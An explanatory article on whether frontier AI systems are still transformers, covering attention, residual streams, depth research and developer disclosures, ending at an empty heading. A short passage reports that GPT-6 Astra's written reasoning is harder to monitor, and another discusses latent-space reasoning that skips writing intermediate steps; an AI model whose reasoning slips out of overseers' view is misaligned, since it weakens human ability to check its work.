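# Are frontier AI systems still transformers? What is known about their architectures and residual streams

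## What is a transformer, and what would count as something else?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, described the design for machine translation. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were developed from this design.

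OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish little about how they build their strongest models, often called frontier models. These models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them through a product or a programming interface but cannot download and inspect them. Evidence about whether they are still transformers is therefore scarce, and the answer also depends on how much a transformer can change and still be called one.

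### The parts in order

Attention is older than the transformer. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces it to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in a University of Montreal laboratory, was working on English-to-French translation. Translation networks at the time were recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence word by word and carried a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers, from each word to the next. Attention let these networks use any word of the original sentence directly. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and dropped recurrence, so a computer could process all the words of a training text at once.

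A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a learned table. In the smallest GPT-2, according to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 blocks. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the network also needs some signal of each token's position.

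The attention layer computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. All three come from the same input, which is how *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for applied mathematicians, explains the name *self*-attention. The layer multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, number by number, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. In a model that writes text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could copy the word it has to predict. Each attention layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters.

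The feed-forward layer then processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, sets some of them to zero or close to it, and shrinks the list back to the original length. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to keep their numbers within a steady range from one block to the next.

Each of the two layers computes a change to the vector it receives, and a residual connection adds that change to the vector. Residual connections became popular in 2015 through an image-recognition network, because they make very deep networks trainable. The **residual stream** is the vector that accumulates these changes at each token position, so each layer reads a vector that includes the output of every earlier layer. The stream's width is how many numbers it holds, 512 in the 2017 design, and every layer's output must have the same width for the addition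 to work.

The name came later than the thing. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group, credit it to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of that paper, which *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) summarises, a block is two additions:

x₁ = x₀ + (the sum of all attention heads, each applied to x₀)

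x₂ = x₁ + (the feed-forward layer applied to x₁)

The residual stream is a running total, not a separately built component. The 2017 design normalised this total after each addition. Most later models normalise only the copy that a layer takes as its input, so the stream remains a plain sum of everything the layers have put into it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that some layers use a small part of the stream as a channel, writing features there that particular later layers read. In GPT-2, one such channel had only three dimensions.

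After the last block, a projection compares the vector with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the end of the text.

### One token through one block

Suppose the text so far is "violin bow", the residual stream holds four numbers at each position, and the network has one block with one attention head. This example uses invented numbers and omits normalisation to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

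The embedding of "bow" is (0, 2, 0, 1), whether the bow belongs to a violinist, an archer or a gift box. In the attention layer, the query from "bow" scores 1.1 against the key from "violin" and 0 against its own key, and softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In this example, after the layer converts the values back to the width of the stream, the value from "violin" is (0, 0, 4, 0) and the value from "bow" is (0, 0, 0, −4). Their weighted average is (0, 0, 3, −1). The layer adds this to the stream, which becomes (0, 2, 3, 0). The third number now contains information about music that was not in the embedding of "bow".

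The feed-forward layer takes only this one vector as input. Suppose one of its internal units adds the second and third numbers, subtracts 4, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Here the result is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the unit switches on and adds its learned vector, (2, 0, 0, 1). The same unit would have computed −2 from the original embedding and stayed off. It responds to the combination of "bow" and music, so it could switch on only after attention had added the information about music.

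| Step | Vector at "bow" | Logit for "hair" | Logit for "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Attention adds | (0, 0, 3, −1) | +3 | −1 |
| Feed-forward layer adds | (2, 0, 0, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Final residual stream | (2, 2, 3, 1) | 5 | 3 |

The final projection in this example uses a vocabulary of only two words, "hair", with the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), and "tie", with the vector (0, 1, 0, 1). From the embedding alone, the model would give "tie" a probability of 95%, but after the block it gives "hair" a probability of 88%. Because the residual stream is a sum, the table shows how much each layer contributes to the result. Researchers analyse real networks in much the same way, though the normalisation steps complicate the calculation.

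### Experts, caches and written reasoning

Most large models now split the feed-forward layer into many parallel networks, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model hold far more parameters (learned numbers) than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, uses roughly 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to the blog post *When architecture becomes infrastructure*.

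The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. These do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the length. In *Hybrid attention*, Sebastian Raschka gives both kinds of growth as the reason for replacing some attention layers.

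A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. In a transformer, what a late layer has computed at one token can reach the following tokens only through attention, and only in still higher layers. It can get back to the bottom of the stack only through the token that the model outputs. A model that needs more sequential steps of computation than it has layers must therefore write out its intermediate results as words or other tokens.

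### Departures, from small to large

Designers have changed nearly every part of this scheme, and the changes differ a good deal in how much of it they leave standing.

The mildest changes are to parts inside a block. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Trinity Large, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Its designers added a gate that scales each number in the output of attention, and put four normalisation steps in each block instead of the usual two. The gate made training more stable and helped with long texts. Mixture of experts is also a change of this kind, since each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network.

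Hybrid models make a larger change. They replace attention in some layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeats a pattern of three such layers followed by one attention layer. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists further examples from Nvidia, IBM and the Chinese developer Moonshot, so hybrids are no longer unusual.

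A model can also apply the same blocks repeatedly before it outputs a token, which makes it a looped transformer. Its operations may all be standard, but it can take more steps before each token without a larger network.

Models that pass hidden states from token to token instead of text depart further from the ordinary transformer. The vector of thousands of numbers from the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom, where an ordinary transformer would take in one token from its vocabulary. This brings back the recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues removed, so in training, the computation for one position can't start until the one before it is finished. It also removes the need to put intermediate results into words. Pathway, a company whose chief executive spoke to Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?*, is among those pursuing models that reason in such a "latent space",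 and it presents this as a move beyond transformers.

The models furthest from the transformer have no attention at all. RWKV and Mamba, the best-known families, rely throughout on a memory of fixed size. Such models are used in products where energy and memory are limited. Latent Space (2024) reported that a version of RWKV had shipped to 1.5 billion Windows machines for Microsoft's on-device assistant. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed these designs, along with hybrids and forms of attention that need less compute, as possible solutions to attention's quadratic scaling. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the alternatives either save only a constant factor in practice or do worse than full attention on capability tests.

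This ordering is rough because the changes are partly independent. A model without attention can still write out its reasoning token by token, and a looped model can also be a hybrid.

Diffusion is a way of generating text rather than an architecture, so it does not belong on the scale. A diffusion model starts with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and improves many positions over several rounds, whereas most language models write from left to right. The network that computes each round can be a transformer, so we can infer almost nothing about a product's blocks from its use of diffusion.

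### Three definitions

The strictest usable definition of a transformer is based on the 2017 design. It requires a stack of blocks, each with full softmax attention and a feed-forward layer, joined by residual connections and normalisation, and each applied once per token. The original had two stacks of six layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT-2 and its successors kept only the decoder, so the definition has to allow decoder-only models; otherwise GPT-2 would not count as a transformer. Apart from that, it allows changes to the parts inside a block but no other changes.

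A wider definition covers the whole family of attention-based models. The Manifold prediction market question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* gives a checkable version, under which a model is a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Models with loops count, and so do models that feed hidden states back, provided that attention still does most of the mixing.

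This definition is hard to apply to hybrids. Under the Manifold wording, linear attention counts as attention. Raschka calls the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3-Next recurrent but also lists the model as a linear-attention hybrid. Both descriptions are fair, because linear attention can be computed as a recurrence with a memory of fixed size. If these layers count only as recurrent, a quarter of the model's mixing layers are attention and it fails the test, but if they count as attention, all of them are and it passes easily. Even RWKV might qualify, since Latent Space refers to its layers as linear attention.

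The loosest definition covers any deep residual network, meaning any stack of layers that add their outputs to a shared vector. All five departures fit this definition, including RWKV and Mamba, and so does the 2015 image-recognition network, which nobody calls a transformer. The definition is too broad, but it identifies the property that matters for studying a residual stream.

| Departure | 2017 design | Attention-based family | Deep residual network |
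|---|---|---|---|
| Altered parts inside a block | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attention replaced in some layers | Excluded | Depends on whether linear attention counts | Allowed |
| Same blocks applied repeatedly | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hidden states passed in place of text | Excluded | Allowed if attention does most of the mixing | Allowed |
| No attention at all | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

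### The Rush and Frankle bet

Two researchers have a bet on whether transformers will still lead the field on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who wrote a widely read line-by-line guide to the 2017 paper, bet against the transformer. Jonathan Frankle, who later became chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet on it. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold market that mirrors the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks that day.

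Rush explained his side of the bet to Chris Potts of Stanford in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). He had been impressed by S4, an attention-free model from a small academic group, and wanted to believe that such a group could still overturn the field. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in the core structure had changed. He already expected to lose the bet. He said that very large training runs have to be planned years ahead, which makes their designers conservative, and that chip makers further entrench the existing architecture by building for it because it already works. Frankle gave an interview in November 2024 whose title described new model architectures as unlikely. According to TubeGraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, he was still confident in the bet because the models in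 wide use were the 2017 design with minor variations.

The bet is still open as of early December 2026. Traders on Manifold have put Frankle's chances at 64%. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), has stood at 90%, though with only 16 forecasters.

"Transformer-like" is looser than the 2017 design and leaves much for the two men to settle in good faith. One Manifold trader reported asking Rush about mixture of experts and being told that it counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids, but no answer is recorded. When Potts asked about diffusion models built from transformer blocks, Rush was not sure they would count and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Other markets have rules meant to settle such cases in advance. On Manifold, *Will the most capable,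 public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components a model must have, including multi-head self-attention, and *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves close calls in favor of the transformer.

A list of components helps only if someone can check a model against it. The models at the top of most language benchmarks are closed, so Rush and Frankle will have to settle their bet largely on what the developers disclose and what outsiders can infer.

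## What does the residual stream do while a model learns?

Even the loosest definition of a transformer includes the residual connection. The case for using it came from image recognition, where researchers found in 2015 that adding layers to a network could make it worse.

### The degradation problem

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network made more errors, even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting (memorising the training data without learning anything general) could not be the cause. In principle, a 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input through unchanged. Training did not reach that solution, even with three times as many steps.

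The remedy was a shortcut around every pair of layers. If the best output for a pair is H(x), the pair only has to learn the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, because the shortcut adds the input x back. For a pair to leave its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. The shortcuts in this comparison add no parameters, so the plain and residual networks differ only in the shortcuts themselves.

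| Depth | Error, plain network | Error, residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up training but hardly changed the final accuracy. They mattered more in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%, compared with 6.43% for the best residual network of the same depth.

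A few months earlier, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber had trained networks with hundreds of layers using a precursor of the residual connection. In *Highway Networks* (2015), they gave each shortcut a gate, a learned unit that controls how much of the input passes. Their fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), explains that they took the idea from the LSTM, a recurrent network. The gate can close the shortcut, whereas a residual connection is always open.

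### Why the gradient survives

Training uses a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the model's error. The computation works backwards from the output, multiplying at each layer by that layer's derivative, which measures how strongly the layer's output responds to its input.

In a plain stack, the signal that reaches the first layer is therefore the product of all the later derivatives. If we treat each derivative as a single number, or gain, then 100 layers with a gain of 0.9 each give a product of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the early layers get almost no information about how to improve. With a gain of 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and the updates are far too large.

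A residual layer computes x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l)). Its derivative is I + F′, where I is the identity (multiplication by one) and F′ is the derivative of the layer's own computation. Over 100 layers the product is

(I + F′₁₀₀) × … × (I + F′₁) = I + (F′₁ + … + F′₁₀₀) + (products of two or more F′)

The first term does not depend on any layer's weights, so an unweakened copy of the gradient reaches every layer. If each F′ is 0.01, the product is about 2.7, and if each is −0.01, it is about 0.37. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived an equivalent form and pointed out that the other terms are unlikely to cancel the first for a whole batch of training examples.

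They also tested whether the shortcut has to be a plain copy. In a network of 54 residual blocks, they multiplied every shortcut by 0.5, which shrinks the direct term to 0.5⁵⁴, less than a millionth of a billionth. Training failed. When they also halved the layers' outputs, the network trained, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% with plain copies. Learned gates on the shortcuts also did worse than plain copies. A gate can learn to stay open, so the gated networks could have represented the better solution, but training didn't find it.

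Vanishing gradients were probably not the problem in the 2015 experiment, though. The plain networks there already had normalisation layers, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients were of a healthy size. They guessed that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly for some other reason, and left the question open. The calculation with 0.9 shows a danger that residual connections remove, but it doesn't explain why they helped in this experiment.

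The identity path does not prevent gradients from growing. If each F′ were 0.9, the residual product would be 1.9¹⁰⁰, roughly 1 followed by 28 zeros. Normalisation helps keep the layers' own contributions small enough to avoid this.

### Normalisation before or after

Post-norm is normalisation after the addition, as in the 2017 transformer, and pre-norm is normalisation of only the layer's input, as in most later models:

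Post-norm: x(l+1) = Norm(x(l) + F(x(l)))

Pre-norm: x(l+1) = x(l) + F(Norm(x(l)))

Post-norm puts a rescaling step on the shortcut itself. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that with post-norm, the gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so a normal learning rate makes training unstable. Practitioners therefore start with a very low rate and raise it gradually, which is called warm-up. The paper also found that pre-norm gradients are well-behaved at the start, and that pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached comparable results in much less time. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that pre-norm models need one extra normalisation after the last layer to control the size of the final output.

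The drawback of pre-norm is that the stream keeps growing. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that adding a vector at right angles to the stream always makes the stream longer, and that a layer's output tends to point partly along the stream, which lengthens it faster. Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. The first update turns the stream by 45 degrees. After 99 updates the stream has length 10, and the next update turns it by less than 6 degrees.

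Later layers could compensate with larger outputs, but these require larger weights, and most training runs include weight decay, which penalises large weights. Normalising the input also discards the stream's length, so a layer can't adjust its output to the length at a particular token. The growth does help stability, because each layer divides its input by a larger number than the layer before, which shrinks F′ and keeps the product above from exploding. But this also pushes late layers towards leaving the stream unchanged.

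The growth of the residual stream may be partly useful. *LayerRoPE* (2026) presents evidence that networks use this growth to encode depth, and that they learn the code through the weights of the normalisation steps. The paper's method improved image models and looped models even though it makes the stream's variance 4 to 100 times larger than in an ordinary model. The important factor seems to be whether the later layers' outputs grow along with the stream.

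### A channel between layers

The addition that carries gradients backwards also lets layers pass information forwards. The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again.

A model that reads "Orla Finch met Orla", with one token per word, should predict "Finch" next. Initially, nothing in the vector at "Finch" relates it to "Orla", so a single attention layer cannot match the two. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the mechanism needs two layers.

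1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "Finch" it copies the identity of "Orla" and adds it to the stream, in a different direction from the one that represents "Finch".
2. A head in a later layer forms a query at the second "Orla" that matches any position whose previous token was "Orla". The key at "Finch" matches.
3. The value at "Finch" contains the identity of that token, which is still in the stream because the early head added to the vector instead of replacing it. The later head copies it to the second "Orla", and the final projection raises the score of "Finch".

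| Step | Stream at "Finch" | Stream at the second "Orla" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | this token: Finch | this token: Orla |
| Early head adds | previous token: Orla | previous token: met |
| Later head adds | nothing relevant | next token: Finch |

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested how the layers divide the work in a small transformer that had learned a task of this kind with 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, while keeping the second layer's activations unchanged, lowered accuracy to 99.98%, so the first layer's output was useful almost entirely as input for the second.

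*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form suddenly during training and argues that they drive in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The sudden change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared with a different dataset. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a token when the word before it had been followed by something else earlier in the text, as one would expect from a mechanism that copies.

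The pattern also appears in larger models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) removed one layer's contribution at a time from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded which later layers changed their output. The effect stood out for a few pairs of layers, some with many layers between them.

### Many short paths

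If every layer can be bypassed, a residual network contains many routes from input to output. Figliolia and Millidge illustrate this with three purely linear layers, W₁, W₂ and W₃. Multiplied out, the network computes eight terms:

x₃ = x₀ + W₁x₀ + W₂x₀ + W₃x₀ + W₂W₁x₀ + W₃W₁x₀ + W₃W₂x₀ + W₃W₂W₁x₀

Only the last term uses the full depth. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) applied this view to an image network with 54 residual blocks, which has 2⁵⁴ such paths. Deleting one block after training removes half of these paths, yet deleting most blocks did not noticeably change the error. Deleting any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance.

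They then measured how much gradient arrives through paths of each length. Most paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it never used long paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. On this account, a residual network trains well because gradients travel through short paths rather than through its whole depth. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) added that the effective paths get longer as training proceeds.

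Those were image networks, and more recent work has tested the idea on language models. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in the Pythia models, a family of open-weight transformers. The first and last layers turned it by large angles, while the middle layers turned it by small, similar angles that were smaller in deeper models. Using about 200 data points from an earlier set of training runs, they also estimated that the part of a model's error that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

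Averaging would produce this pattern, because if many layers make similar estimates with independent errors, doubling the number of layers halves the mean squared error. Gradual refinement along a smooth path can give the same scaling, so Liu and colleagues compared the models with small artificial networks and concluded that averaging is the more likely explanation. Induction heads are compatible with this explanation because they need a path through only two attention layers.

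### Training without shortcuts

Deleting a layer from a residual network leaves its shortcut in place. Removing the shortcuts is a much harsher test, and for years deep transformers failed it. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, confirmed that a standard transformer of 36 blocks learns almost nothing without them, even with normalisation. (The first author is Bobby He of Oxford, not the Kaiming He of the 2015 paper.)

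They identify a cause specific to attention. Attention averages vectors across positions, so after many rounds every position holds nearly the same vector and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. This failure is called rank collapse. A residual connection prevents it by adding each position's own vector back in. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites a matching result from image transformers, where training fails catastrophically without the residual connections around attention but suffers only modestly without those around the feed-forward layers, which don't average across positions.

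Bobby He and colleagues changed how attention starts out so that the layers together keep the positions distinct at the beginning of training. Their transformers trained without shortcuts or normalisation, but took about five times as many steps to match a standard model.

The disadvantage of removing shortcuts has since shrunk. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models without shortcuts, using a more elaborate optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), carefully chosen starting weights and an adjustment to attention that varies with depth. After the same number of training steps, their model averaged 43.5% on eight multiple-choice tests, against 45.2% for the best residual model. Guessing would score about 35%, so the gap is larger than it looks. Each step also took nearly three times as long as in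 a residual model with the usual optimiser. A faster optimiser almost eliminated this slowdown but left the model with a higher training loss.

The model without shortcuts had one clear advantage, which was that it lost less performance when its numbers were stored with fewer bits to save memory and time. Residual streams develop a few extremely large values, which cause trouble at low precision. With 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations, the residual model's score fell from 45.2% to 34.8%, no better than guessing, while the model without shortcuts still scored 41.4%. Ji and colleagues used a deliberately simple rounding method, and commercial systems have better ways to handle large values. Transformers can therefore learn without a residual stream at moderate depth, but the evidence so far gives developers of large models little reason to remove it.

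### Late layers that contribute little

A growing stream should make late layers weaker, and several groups have found that they are. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on the predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half of the network seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

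They also looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems, and found none in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or in questions with more steps, though the samples were small (20 examples for each level of difficulty). Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Qwen-2.5 family in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* Larger models used more layers, but about the same share of their total. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the models they came from, so their better reasoning appears to come from the extra text.

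In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in depth. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the model's loss by more than 10%. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layers | Effective | Weak | Perplexity |
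|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The paper's text gives the shallowest model a usefulness score of 0.75, while its table implies 1, but the trend is the same either way. Going from 12 to 32 layers added 6 effective layers and 14 weak ones, though the deepest model was still the best of the four.

Researchers often cite the stream's similarity from one layer to the next as a sign of unused depth, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The stream is a running total, and running totals look alike even when every new term is different. If 32 layers each add a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, the totals after 31 and 32 layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein,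 2026) introduces a measure of how many distinct states the stream passes through. Its baseline is the value for layers that write entirely different things, which is always below 2, however deep the network. Fifteen of the sixteen models tested fell below that baseline, mostly because their layers' updates resemble each other. Gahtan and colleagues caution that this does not prove that layers go unused. The experiments that skip or replace layers are better evidence, because they measure what a layer does to the output.

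The weakness of late layers also depends on how developers build and train a model. Muhtar and colleagues found that mixture of experts, stronger weight decay, longer training texts and sharing keys and values between attention heads all slowed the stream's growth and made layers more useful. A 32-layer model that combined such measures scored 4.6 points higher on downstream tests than one trained without them. Most large models now use mixture of experts, so results from Llama 3.1 70B, which does not, may overstate the problem in newer systems. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models which start shallow and gain layers during training make more use of the later ones. Other designers have changed the stream itself, for instance with hyper-connections, which replace it with several parallel streams.

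## What have the leading developers said about the architecture of their models?

Csordás and colleagues could measure each layer of Llama 3.1 70B because Meta had published the model's weights. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the most direct evidence about those models is what their developers have written. Apart from research papers, this mostly means system cards and model cards, which companies publish when they launch a model. These cards deal mainly with safety tests and benchmark scores. Since 2020, their descriptions of architecture have shrunk from full tables of dimensions to a phrase or less.

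### OpenAI

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for others to rebuild most of the design. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, a residual stream of 12,288 numbers, and 96 blocks with 96 attention heads each. The paper gives the corresponding figures for seven smaller versions, the smallest of which has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

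GPT-3 has the same design as GPT-2, except that its attention layers alternate between full attention and a sparse kind that covers only nearby tokens. It therefore already does not meet the strictest definition of a transformer, which requires full attention in every block.

With figures like these, outsiders can check a description against itself. An attention layer has four weight matrices (for queries, keys, values and the output), each with width × width parameters. GPT-3's feed-forward layer, which is four times as wide inside, takes another 8 × width². A block therefore has about 12 × width² parameters:

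12 × 12,288² × 96 blocks ≈ 173.9 billion

The embedding table adds 50,257 × 12,288 parameters, or about 0.6 billion. The total is within half a billion of the published figure, so the description can't be missing any large component. The same numbers imply a KV cache of about 2.4 million values per token.

OpenAI stopped publishing such figures with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the network a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token, but gives no other details of the architecture, including its size, citing competition and safety. The system card for GPT-4o (2024) calls that model "autoregressive", meaning that it produces each piece of output from the pieces before it, which a network without any attention could also do.

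The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name an architecture. It covers training data filtering and the use of reinforcement learning to teach the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The bet on pre-training could be a new network design, but it could equally be new data or a larger training run.

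In the post, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra may need fewer steps because a new architecture does more computation before each token, but better training of the old design could have the same effect.

OpenAI also filed a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of training text, the highest of three bands on the form, whereas the GPT-3 paper reported 300 billion. The form has fields for data sources, crawlers and copyright, but none for architecture. OpenAI does describe Astra there as a "text-output model", although its training data included images, audio and video.

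OpenAI has disclosed much more about models that people can download. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b with a model card that describes a mixture-of-experts transformer with 36 layers, 128 experts per layer and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers. Two days later it launched GPT-5 without publishing comparable figures. Anyone who downloads a model can count its layers, so withholding the number would have achieved nothing. The contrast suggests that how much OpenAI discloses depends on whether the weights are public, and that the amount disclosed is weak evidence of how unusual a design is.

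### Google DeepMind

Google has also withheld dimensions, but it has continued to name the type of network. Its technical report on Gemini 1.0 (2023) describes transformer decoders with efficient forms of attention, such as multi-query attention. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which makes the KV cache smaller. In the February 2024 announcement of Gemini 1.5, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis wrote that the model was built on the company's research on "Transformer and MoE [mixture of experts] architecture".

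Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the next generation as "sparse mixture-of-experts" transformers that accept text, images and audio. "Sparse" means that a router sends each token to only a few experts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) repeats the description almost word for word and cites Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper beside the word "transformer". It does not give the number of layers, width, parameter count or type of attention.

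Both cards also attribute part of the improvement over earlier models to unspecified "developments to the model architecture". Google therefore changed the architecture at least twice but kept the same label for it. The changes could be as small as a different normalisation step or as large as a new kind of attention layer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) both refer to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers to Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model's starting point. A reader must therefore go back three models, to a sentence from November 2025, to learn what kind of network Gemini 3.6 Flash is. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so they probably have fewer parameters than Gemini 3 Pro. If so, these references apply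 to the type of network but not its dimensions.

Gemini 4 begins a new series, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarised the 14-page card in *Gemini 4 Argon*. His summary covers the training data, Google's own chips and software, the intended uses and the limitations, but doesn't mention the architecture. This is weak evidence that Google has dropped the description it had repeated for years, because the summary is brief and concentrates on safety, so he may have left that sentence out.

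Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes another Gemini 4 model by its scores, its price and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google calls a transformer, has a window of the same size, so the window isn't evidence of a new kind of network.

Google also builds other kinds of models. Its model cards cover RecurrentGemma, a small open-weight model that combines recurrent layers with attention to nearby tokens, and DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026. The fact that Google made a new Gemini therefore does not guarantee that it is a standard transformer.

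### Anthropic

Anthropic stated in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that Claude models use a transformer architecture. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and introduces them as "a new large language model". The section on training covers the web crawler, data cleaning and the later training that gives Claude its character, but does not name a type of network. "Large language model" describes what the system does, and people also use the term for RWKV and Mamba, which have no attention.

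The card includes a chapter of what Anthropic calls white-box analyses, in which researchers monitor the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Any neural network has activations, so this doesn't identify the architecture either. Anthropic's interpretability papers give more detail than its system cards about the internals of some Claude models.

### xAI and Meta

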